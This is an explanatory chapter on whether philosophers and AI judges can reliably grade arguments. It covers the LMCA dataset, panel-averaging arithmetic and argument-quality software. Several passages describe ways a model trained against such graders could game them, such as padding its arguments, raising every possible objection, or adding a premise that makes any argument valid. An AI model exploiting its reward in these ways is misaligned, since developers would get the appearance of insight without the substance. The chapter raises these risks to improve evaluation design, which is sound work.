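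However, the effect on principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had only 66 philosophers in the condition closest to the original, too few for a fair comparison. They did find a different effect with a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, so nobody has to push. Of the philosophers who read this version, 32% later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Philosophers' views on theories are therefore probably more stable than their intuitions, but not completely so.

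Philosophers also disagree a great deal with one another. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About six in ten favoured compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. In ethics, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics each attracted roughly a third. If exactly one of these three theories is right, and each philosopher holds just one of them, then about two-thirds of philosophers hold a wrong one. The actual share is less clear because respondents could endorse several answers, as the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* notes.

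Disagreement on this scale makes it risky to reward a model for agreeing with a randomly chosen philosopher. But it is much weaker evidence about whether that philosopher can grade, since a compatibilist and someone who denies free will can both mark down an essay that confuses determinism with the idea that our choices make no difference. Bourget and Chalmers also found that opinions had changed since their 2009 survey, so even a majority view may not last.

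If grades depend partly on whether the grader agrees with the conclusion, the choice of graders affects the result. The forum post compares the full sample with a narrower group from the kinds of departments that took part in 2009. The narrower group has a larger share of philosophers from Britain and from the analytic tradition, and a smaller share who believe in God. The post concentrates on this group because its author expects it to be "more elite, influential, and reasonable". A developer might hire graders from the same departments for the same reason, and they might then give arguments for God's existence lower grades than the profession as a whole would.

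### Assessing arguments

Some evidence suggests that philosophers are good at evaluating arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than several other groups, including schoolteachers. In another study they cite, philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short mathematics problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. These results may be due more to the kind of person who takes up philosophy than to the training. In a third study, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a reasoning puzzle.

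In a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reported in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, most respondents believed in moral expertise, but they disagreed about what it consists of. If it is mainly analysis, meaning the ability to draw distinctions and spot gaps in arguments, a philosopher could have it and still be as easily swayed as anyone else by the order in which trolley cases are presented. This account would fit the experiments fairly well and would support Cooper and colleagues' decision to have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions.

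None of these experiments measured how closely philosophers agree when they independently mark the same essays or referee the same papers. A developer could measure this cheaply by giving 50 essays to pairs of markers who don't see each other's grades. Cooper and colleagues have measured agreement on a narrower task, rating critiques of a stated position. Even high agreement would need careful interpretation because of the arithmetic of panels.

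### Recognising Dennett

Graders may also reward an essay because it sounds like good philosophy. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) gives some idea of how easily a model can learn to sound that way. Schwitzgebel and other researchers trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did about as well as chance (20%).

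The experts clearly had some ability to recognise Dennett's answer. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise it, a score of 51% means that they recognised it about 39% of the time. But the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that experts did worse than expected. The model they faced was also far weaker than current ones.

The experiment shows that a model can pick up a philosopher's manner well enough to fool specialists about half the time. A grader who gives credit for that manner would therefore reward something a model can learn by imitation, with or without the thinking that usually goes with it in Dennett's work. The experiment doesn't show that the experts thought the model's answers were as good as Dennett's, because their task was to identify the author. An expert might have mistaken a poor answer for one of Dennett's weaker ones, or decided that a model's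 answer wasn't his because it seemed better than Dennett's.

### Averaging a panel

The usual remedy for unreliable graders is to hire more of them and average their grades. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that the error in one philosopher's grade has a variance of 1.0. Half of it is individual, such as a bad mood or a personal dislike of long footnotes, and the other half is shared by every grader on the panel. With n graders,

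error variance of the average = 0.5 + 0.5/n

| Graders | Shared error | Remaining individual error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

Ten graders nearly halve the error. Another ninety hardly reduce it any further, and no number of graders can bring it below 0.5.

Philosophical schools and fashions can lead graders to make the same errors. Philosophers who trained in the same departments tend to have read the same books, and they may find the same premises too obvious to question. An essay on a fashionable topic may also seem more important to every grader now than it will in thirty years. This influence does no harm if the school or fashion happens to be right, but the panel's average grade can't show whether it is.

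A developer can sometimes turn shared error into individual error. If all ten graders read Push before Switch, the order shifts their judgments in the same direction, but much of this effect averages out if each grader gets the cases in a random order. The developer could do the same with framing by giving half the graders a version of the essay that counts lives saved instead of deaths, but rewriting every essay would take a lot of work.

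Drawing graders from different schools also reduces error. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 in shared error comes from the grader's school and 0.2 from assumptions common to the whole profession. Ten graders from one school still have a total error of 0.55. If five come from each of two schools with unrelated biases, the total is 0.2 + 0.3/2 + 0.5/10 = 0.40. With ten graders from ten such schools, it is 0.28. Adding schools doesn't reduce the 0.2 from the profession's common assumptions, or the error from any fashion that all the schools follow.

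Agreement among graders won't reveal the errors they share. Suppose the essays' true merit and each grader's error both have a variance of 1. If all of the error is individual, any two graders' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If half the error variance is shared, the correlation rises to 0.75, although each grader is as inaccurate as before. A developer who selected graders for their agreement might end up with a panel from a single philosophical school.

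Shared error also limits how much a panel helps when a model's answers are selected for high scores. When a developer keeps the best of 100 answers, replacing one grader with ten who share half their error raises the winner's gain in insight only from the earlier 1.8 points to 2.0. If the ten shared none of their error, the gain would be 2.4. The panel removes most of the advantage an answer gets from one grader's quirks. But the part of the winner's lead that comes from shared weaknesses rises slightly, from 0.9 points to 1.0, because those weaknesses have more effect on which answer wins once individual quirks have less.

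## Is it easier to grade arguments than conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated arguments. They reasoned that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions because people who disagree about a theory can still agree on how good an objection to it is. Each item pairs a position, a text that states or defends some claim, with a critique that tries to refute it. Raters score how much the critique damages the position, which they can usually do without deciding whether the position is true.

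They argue that grading should be easier still when the rater can see what an argument is responding to. They admit that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically, and they rely on the state of philosophy as evidence. Few of its big debates have ended, but both sides often accept that the same arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments instead of answers. They also claim that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions, because people deciding what they think about a philosophical question look for arguments and weigh them.

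It can also help to ask about one quality of an argument at a time, because a single grade would hide how arguments differ. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite is hard to dispute but concerns an unusual case. The objection that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer in trolley cases challenges the core of the theory but always relies on intuition.

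### What the raters score

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell exactly what the critique argues? |
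| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

The rubric defines centrality and strength in terms of credence, or degree of belief. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X alone would lower the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, here about 17%.

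The product of strength and centrality is more reliable than either score alone. One critique in the dataset objects that approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces people to think strategically. One rater gave it a strength of 0.67 and a centrality of 0.50, while another gave it 0.94 and 0.34, but the products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32. Whether an objection is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one often depends on how the rater describes its target.

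Several rules in the rubric guard against easy ways to score well. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", gets a strength of 0. So does an objection that anyone holding the position would obviously already know about, such as merely saying that a policy might have downsides. If a position is ambiguous, the critique has to work on the plausible reading least favorable to the critique.

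### Where the material comes from

The September 2025 version contained 442 positions and 951 rated critiques. The team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 68 were largely written by models, 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and the rest came from other datasets or were written by hand. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, which the team selected from a much larger set. The selection included critiques on which the team's best model judges disagreed, so that the dataset would contain cases those judges find hard.

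Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, and two others a few dozen each. A short item took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. According to the announcement of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The team has not made the dataset public, which makes it less likely that models see the ratings during training, but researchers can request access.

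### How to score a judge

The team tests a model by asking it to rate the critiques and comparing its ratings with the experts'. The obvious measure, average squared error, is a poor one because it rewards hedging. Only a few leading models beat a program that gives every critique the average overall score, a little over 0.3. The paper uses two other measures instead, and lower is better on both.

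The weighted pairwise ranking error measures only how well a model orders critiques of the same position. If the expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model loses 0.02 for preferring the lower-rated one, 0.01 for rating them equally, and nothing for ordering them correctly. It loses a full point for reversing critiques that the expert rated 1 and 0. The team averages these losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Random ratings scored 0.173, which should be about half the maximum loss, so a judge that reversed every pair would score roughly 0.35.

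The custom weighted loss compares the scores themselves. With Δ for the absolute difference between the expert's score and the model's,

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, the other dimensions mean little, and the loss is simply 0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

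One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. It runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The position is that both premises are descriptive, since one reports what somebody believes and the other reports that her beliefs are true. One critique is that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated this critique as excellent, but Cooper thought it was worthless.

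| Dimension | Cooper | Opus 4 | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity, dead weight, single issue | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.73 |

Opus 4 confused reporting a belief with endorsing it. An atheist can truthfully say that the Pope believes in God, and premise 1 would be true even if Bertie had no obligations, because "ought" appears there only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. The problem is in premise 2. If "everything she believes" includes her moral beliefs, the premise implies that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. If it covers only her beliefs about ordinary facts, the conclusion doesn't follow. Another critique in the dataset locates the "ought" in premise 2, and Cooper gave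 it an overall score of 1.

Opus 4 even remarked that premise 1 was grammatically descriptive before deciding that it implicitly contained a norm. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without thinking very much. Showing models some rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

This mistake could affect the two measures very differently. If Opus 4 had given the good critique 0.95, it would have had no ranking error, despite its loss of 0.73 on the worthless one. That loss might not matter to a developer who only wants to pick the better of two arguments, but it would matter a great deal to one who wants to know whether a model has produced a good argument at all.

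Cooper's correctness score for the bad critique is questionable. She gave it 0, which the rubric reserves for texts in which every statement is wrong, but the critique correctly says that the argument is valid. Oesterheld gave it 0.2. The difference changes the model's loss by only 0.02, and all three raters put the overall score at 0.05 or less. They could agree so closely because the fault is almost a matter of logic, but the faults in many philosophical arguments are less clear-cut.

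### Do the raters agree?

Cooper and colleagues used the custom weighted loss to compare Cooper's first ratings with those of each of the other main raters and of OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in their study.

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

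People therefore agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, but not by a huge margin. The team concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance.

A closer test used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated every critique and two more rated some, without seeing each other's scores. They then met for 7 to 8 hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average loss was 0.169.

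This comparison favours the raters somewhat, because each of them helped to determine the average. If four raters had independent errors of the same size, an equally accurate outsider would appear to be about 29% further from their average than they were. That is too little to explain why GPT-5 did so much worse than the raters did in their final ratings, but they made those ratings after hours of discussion, which GPT-5 did not have. Their initial ratings are the fairer comparison, and GPT-5 is closer to the raters on those.

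Cooper's own loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she reviewed her ratings before the meetings. She could consult model judges' verdicts as she did this, but the team's impression was that rereading helped much more. A single careful reading by an experienced rater apparently leaves a good deal of error, and most of the dataset has not been reviewed this way.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion brought nearly all of them to within 0.3. On one critique, the raters largely agreed about its strength although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which is what the thesis predicts. Three large disagreements remained:

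- In one case, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another concerned the claim that poverty doesn't limit freedom, because only other people's active interference can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The published overall scores range from 0.35 to 0.78.
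- The last concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique says that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account, and the published scores range from 0.13 to 0.70.

### How well do models judge arguments?

In the 2025 ranking, GPT-5 had a weighted ranking error of 0.080, Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 0.146. Two small models did no better than random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better, even though training a model to please users could have made it a worse critic. The confidence intervals were about ±0.02, so the order at the top is uncertain.

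The choice of measure affects the models' ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came 12th on ranking error but 24th out of 29 on the custom weighted loss. It often scored the better of two critiques higher, but its scores were far from the experts'.

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015. They suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. However, they prompted every model to think step by step, so even the models without a thinking mode could write out some reasoning.

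These were 2025 models, and later evidence is more favourable to reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from the group behind LMCA, tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a small evaluation. Its ranking error was 0.065 when it had to give a number straight away and 0.050 when it could reason first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the errors were 0.108 and 0.100. The earlier and later findings are compatible, because the follow-up compared reasoning with no written reasoning at all, and a little reasoning may help a judge even if a thinking mode adds nothing more.

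LMCA now makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench, the decision theory test, make up 20% each. Epoch AI explains that the index's LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, rather than either of the paper's measures. Correlation doesn't depend on how generous a judge is, so a model that adds 0.2 to every rating gets the same score.

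Expert ratings are noisy, and the team estimates from the agreement between raters that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two tests, that judge's index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it did better than Opus 5 on many outside benchmarks. These figures don't cover models released since. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, so Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later. Part of the index doesn't depend on judging arguments, so a model with perfect scores on consistency and decision theory would get 40 points without rating any critiques.

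### From judging arguments to writing them

A model that can recognise a good objection may not be able to think of one. LMCA can also be used to test whether a model can write good objections. Suppose the dataset has three rated critiques of a position. One model writes a fourth, and a second model grades it, given the rubric and the three rated critiques. Those examples show the second model what counts as a good objection to that particular position, which the rubric alone would not. Cooper and colleagues report that the grades are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

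The same setup could provide a reward signal, but the judge would then be scoring model-written text, which it is likely to overrate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that, among critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower, an untrained Qwen judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. Some of this difference may be because the team deliberately included some critiques that model judges overrated. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen gave none of the bad critiques in that test set a score of 0.9 or more. Across five ways of dividing the data, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8.

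The group wants to train models against such a judge next, and it expects them to find many ways to exploit it. One might come from the rubric, which is supposed to give a critique with nine bad arguments and one good one the same product of centrality and strength as a critique with only the good one. This makes sense for measuring how much of the position survives, but a model rewarded mainly for that product could learn to raise every objection it can think of. Its scores for correctness and single issue would fall, so a developer would need to give those scores enough weight in the reward.

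### Problems with the ratings

Nearly every rating target in LMCA includes the judgment of one person, Cooper. The 2026 version has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating and more than half have only one. Cooper and colleagues say that the other raters largely agree with her, that they discuss large disagreements, and that she has rechecked the ratings where she and the best model judges disagreed most. These checks remove careless errors, but if she rechecks only where the models disagree with her, any mistake she shares with them will stay in the data.

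The other raters are also close colleagues. Four of the six wrote the paper together, and the same four worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, when they launched the index. As the previous chapter explained for panels, the raters' agreement can't reveal an assumption they all make, and neither can the ceiling of 85, which is based on that agreement. The rubric may contain some of these assumptions. Under it, raters are to read a position fairly literally and favour the reading that is hardest on the critique. A philosopher who expects a critic to reconstruct what an author was trying to say might, with good reason, grade the same critiques quite differently. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. They could test this by having philosophers from other traditions rate the 52 test critiques, first by their own standards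 and then with the rubric.

Raters' views about conclusions can still affect their ratings. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, the rater more or less has to judge whether God exists. In the example about legs, a rater who finds the comparison compelling will probably also reject the view of freedom that it attacks. Such examples are called intuition pumps, and the experiments in the previous chapter found that philosophers' intuitions about cases can depend on the order in which they read the cases. LMCA's raters usually see the critiques of a position one after another, so the order could affect their scores too. Cooper and colleagues reply that contested conclusions and intuitions caused much less disagreement among the raters than differences of interpretation did.

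Raters also sometimes disagreed about how much background knowledge to apply when scoring a critique. For example, one position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone in particular, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that view plausible at first, but it has well-known problems. A rater can score the critique on its initial appeal or take those problems into account. Cooper and colleagues count such cases among the problems of interpretation, which were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. But they also think the need for context supports their thesis, because a position that included the relevant background would leave less for the rater to decide.

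A judge could also do well by recognising from a critique's style who wrote it. The team hides the source of each critique from the raters, but admits that they can often tell when a model wrote it. Models' critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team says that the long ones it wrote itself are almost always strong. Suppose that half the critiques come from models and average 0.2, that the other half average 0.5, and that scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge that could only tell the halves apart would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the experts, and so an LMCA score of 45.

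To test for this, the group gave its trained judge rewritten versions of the critiques. The judge's ratings barely changed, and the improvement from training remained. This rules out explanations that depend on exact wording, although *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that other superficial cues might survive a rewrite. The test also covers only the model. If the experts marked a critique down because it sounded like a chatbot, their own ratings are biased, and detecting that would require them to grade disguised critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) avoided the most obvious cue by using only the 763 critiques written by people to check whether its training had affected models' conceptual reasoning.

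None of these tests directly compares grading arguments with grading conclusions. The thesis is that arguments are easier to evaluate, but the published validation measures agreement only about critiques. The team could also ask the raters how likely each position is to be true, and compare the spread of those answers with the spread of their critique ratings. Easy cases would need to be analyzed separately, because it takes little skill to agree that a very weak critique is bad. The raters found it hard to choose precise strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, and sometimes could find no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3 in that range.

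Even accurate ratings of individual critiques would not be enough to judge a position, because critiques can overlap. Suppose three critiques would each, taken alone, reduce a position's credibility by a quarter. If they make independent points, about 42% of its original credibility remains. If they make the same point in different words, 75% remains. A rater would have to consider the critiques together to know whether they overlap, but LMCA's raters score them one at a time.

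## Can argument quality be measured automatically?

A model in training can write arguments far faster than experts like LMCA's can rate them. Software that measured argument quality directly would remove this bottleneck. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of language technology, have been trying to build such software for more than fifteen years. Their programs find, assess and write arguments, for uses such as feedback on student essays, search engines for arguments, and machines that debate people.

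### Fifteen dimensions

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on theories going back to Aristotle to list what makes an argument good. Its taxonomy has three main dimensions (logical cogency, rhetorical effectiveness and dialectical reasonableness), eleven narrower ones, and a score for overall quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes it as the taxonomy researchers most often adopt.

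One of their examples is the argument that the death penalty is wrong because even murderers have a right to life that nothing can take away, and execution violates it. The last column below shows the scores one reader might give, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Dimension | What the grader asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** (logical) | Do acceptable premises support the conclusion? | 2 |
| Local acceptability | Is each premise worth believing? | 2 |
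| Local relevance | Does each premise bear on the conclusion? | 3 |
| Local sufficiency | Are the premises together enough? | 2 |
| **Effectiveness** (rhetorical) | Does it persuade its audience? | 2 |
| Credibility | Does the author seem trustworthy? | 2 |
| Emotional appeal | Do the feelings it creates make readers more open to it? | 2 |
| Clarity | Is the language unambiguous and to the point? | 3 |
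| Appropriateness | Does the style suit the issue? | 3 |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? | 2 |
| **Reasonableness** (dialectical) | Does it help to resolve the issue? | 2 |
| Global acceptability | Would the audience accept this way of arguing? | 3 |
| Global relevance | Does it help people reach a conclusion? | 2 |
| Global sufficiency | Does it answer the objections one would expect? | 1 |
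| **Overall quality** | | 2 |

Much of the philosophical dispute falls under local acceptability. Wachsmuth and colleagues follow theorists who replace truth with acceptability, because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. A Kantian might give the first premise a 3, and someone who thinks murderers forfeit their rights might give it a 1. The taxonomy gives them a place to record their disagreement but no way to settle it.

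Three of the researchers scored 320 posts from online debate sites on all 15 dimensions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The two who agreed most reached an alpha of only 0.51 on overall quality and 0.26 on emotional appeal. Only one post earned a majority score of 3 for answering objections, which is a large part of what philosophers do.

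The correlation of 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness is the most worrying figure for a developer who wants to reward insight rather than persuasiveness. Logical arguments may simply be more persuasive, but graders may also form one general impression and repeat it in every column. *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* (Ivanova and Gubelmann, 2025) reports some signs of this. In a second dataset, one annotator gave identical scores for logic, rhetoric and dialectic to 75% of the texts. Among the original three annotators, one gave the local and global versions of sufficiency the same score 82% of the time. Low scores were so common on both versions that about half would have matched by chance, so the agreement is above chance, but by less than the 82% suggests.

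They argue that nobody can judge an isolated argument dialectically, so they recommend judging single arguments on logic alone and removing acceptability from the logical criteria. Whether a premise is acceptable, or an objection needs an answer, depends on who is arguing with whom, and annotators who don't know this may each imagine their own opponent. LMCA's raters have less of this problem because they see the position that each critique attacks.

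### What crowds find convincing

Most of the software learned from much simpler data. For *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected 16,000 pairs of arguments from debate websites. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, and crowd workers picked the more convincing one. The researchers turned these choices into rankings and trained models to predict them. The models agreed with the crowd on 76 to 78% of pairs from topics left out of training. IBM produced similar collections of ranked arguments while building a debating machine, one of which limited arguments to 36 words.

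A model trained on such data learns what untrained readers like. Suppose two arguments defend free will. One carefully separates two meanings of "could have done otherwise". The other argues that free will must be real because we praise and blame people every day. If most workers pick the second, training penalises the model for preferring the first. The model can't learn from this data that the workers were wrong, because the labels consist entirely of their choices.

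Comparisons with the taxonomy give some evidence about what these choices measure. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that Habernal and Gurevych's labels really reflect rhetorical effectiveness. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports a similar check on crowd ratings. Researchers scored 100 of the rated arguments on the taxonomy and found that the crowd's ratings correlated most with effectiveness. Predictions from a computer model later gave the same result for the whole collection.

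Expert ratings of arguments can be partly predicted from length alone. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, tested how well simple text features predict the average scores of three experts. A program that always guessed the mean was off by 0.45 points on overall quality. One that used only length measures, such as word and sentence counts, was off by 0.36, and adding vocabulary, style, evidence and four other kinds of feature brought no improvement (0.37). A model rewarded by this program could therefore raise its score by padding its arguments.

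IBM's 36-word limit prevents padding, but Wachsmuth and Werner note that it also prevents deeper reasoning. A familiar argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, takes 31 words: "If only pleasure mattered, refusing a machine that guaranteed a lifetime of pleasure would be irrational. Refusing isn't irrational, because friendship and knowledge matter too. So pleasure isn't all that matters." That leaves five words to answer the objection that people refuse the machine merely because they prefer the life they are used to.

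### Newer models, older labels

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks and tests eleven language models on them. Most scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong answers and missed ones. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best. With four examples in the prompt, it scored 0.66 on tasks about an argument's perspective (such as which side it takes), 0.60 on finding the parts of arguments, 0.56 on tasks such as spotting fallacies, and 0.48 on judging quality. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that judging quality is the hardest of these skills for models. Larger models were only slightly better at it than smaller ones from the same family.

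Stronger models have come out since, but a higher score would be hard to interpret. The answer key for the quality tasks includes IBM's rankings and the 2017 expert scores, so a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the crowd, even if it noticed a fallacy that the crowd missed. Noisy labels may also explain why model size made so little difference, since no model can predict the random part of a rating.

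Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) use no ratings in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their Argument Reasoning Tasks dataset, a model has to select a component missing from an argument, such as a premise or the conclusion, with arguments drawn from seven genres. They tested four models and report that the tasks exposed clear limitations in how models reason outside formal logic and mathematics. The correct answer is what the original speaker argued, which is a fact about the text, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to judge whether the argument was any good.

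### Rebuilding an argument

Argument mining is the task of identifying the premises and conclusions in a text and how they are connected. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) represents the result as a graph, with separate links for two kinds of attack. Suppose someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained. A critic can rebut the argument by denying that the lawn is wet, or undercut it by pointing out that the sprinkler was on, which accepts the premise but challenges its link to the conclusion. Undercuts are common in philosophy. For instance, someone who traces our moral intuitions to evolution usually grants that we have them but denies that they are evidence.

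Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, go further and have a program check the logic. Their system, GAAR, works in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, then rewrites the text as numbered premises and a conclusion, adding any premises that the author left unstated.
2. The model translates each line into a logical formula.
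3. A solver checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they couldn't, the argument is valid. The solver then deletes premises that no proof uses.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English, and a model acting as judge decides whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the loop starts again with the judge's comments.

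Steps 2 and 3 are the closest thing to a verifier in this field, but the solver can only check the formulas it gets. In one example, the original author argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents a potential human being from developing. GAAR's first version of the argument relied on the general principle that if two practices both prevent such development and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver accepted the argument as valid, but the judge rejected the principle as too broad, since it would also cover abstinence. The second version used a narrower principle, that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in preventing such development, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion.

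A philosopher could reasonably prefer either version. An opponent can offer forced sterilisation as a counterexample to the first, because it also prevents potential human beings from developing and nobody should allow it. The second avoids the counterexample by assuming the step that opponents of abortion deny. The solver can't help to choose between them, and the choice largely determines how good the argument looks.

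Validity is also easy to fake. Ryu and colleagues note that anyone can make a non-deductive argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For example, "grass is green; if grass is green, God exists; therefore God exists" is valid. A model rewarded for validity could add such a premise to every argument, and the whole dispute would then be about whether that premise is true.

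Reconstructing arguments may be more useful for training models than for scoring arguments. Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on arguments from seven sources, including news articles and debate websites, to create a training set called Arguinas. They report that models that first learned to reconstruct arguments did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models that hadn't. Training on Arguinas helped more than training on either of two earlier reconstruction datasets, especially when there was little training data for the task itself.

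ArgBench reports a less encouraging result for a related exercise. Ajjour and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on argument mining and then on a target task. It did not beat a copy trained on the target task alone on any of the five target tasks, though it came close on rating arguments (0.552 against 0.554). Most mining tasks only require labelling the text, while reconstruction also requires working out what the author left unsaid. This may be why reconstruction transfers better to other tasks, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

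### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) tested this skill on arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model had to supply either the conclusion, given the premises, or the premises, given the conclusion. Another model compared its answers with a reference version. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

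These scores look poor, but much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. Asked for all the conclusions that followed, models often listed three to six, when the reference had one. With P for the share of a model's answers that are right and R for the share of reference claims that it finds,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that gives the right conclusion along with three others has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.4. Models also lost marks when they split a reference claim such as "deception and promise-breaking are wrong" into two correct claims, because neither matched the whole.

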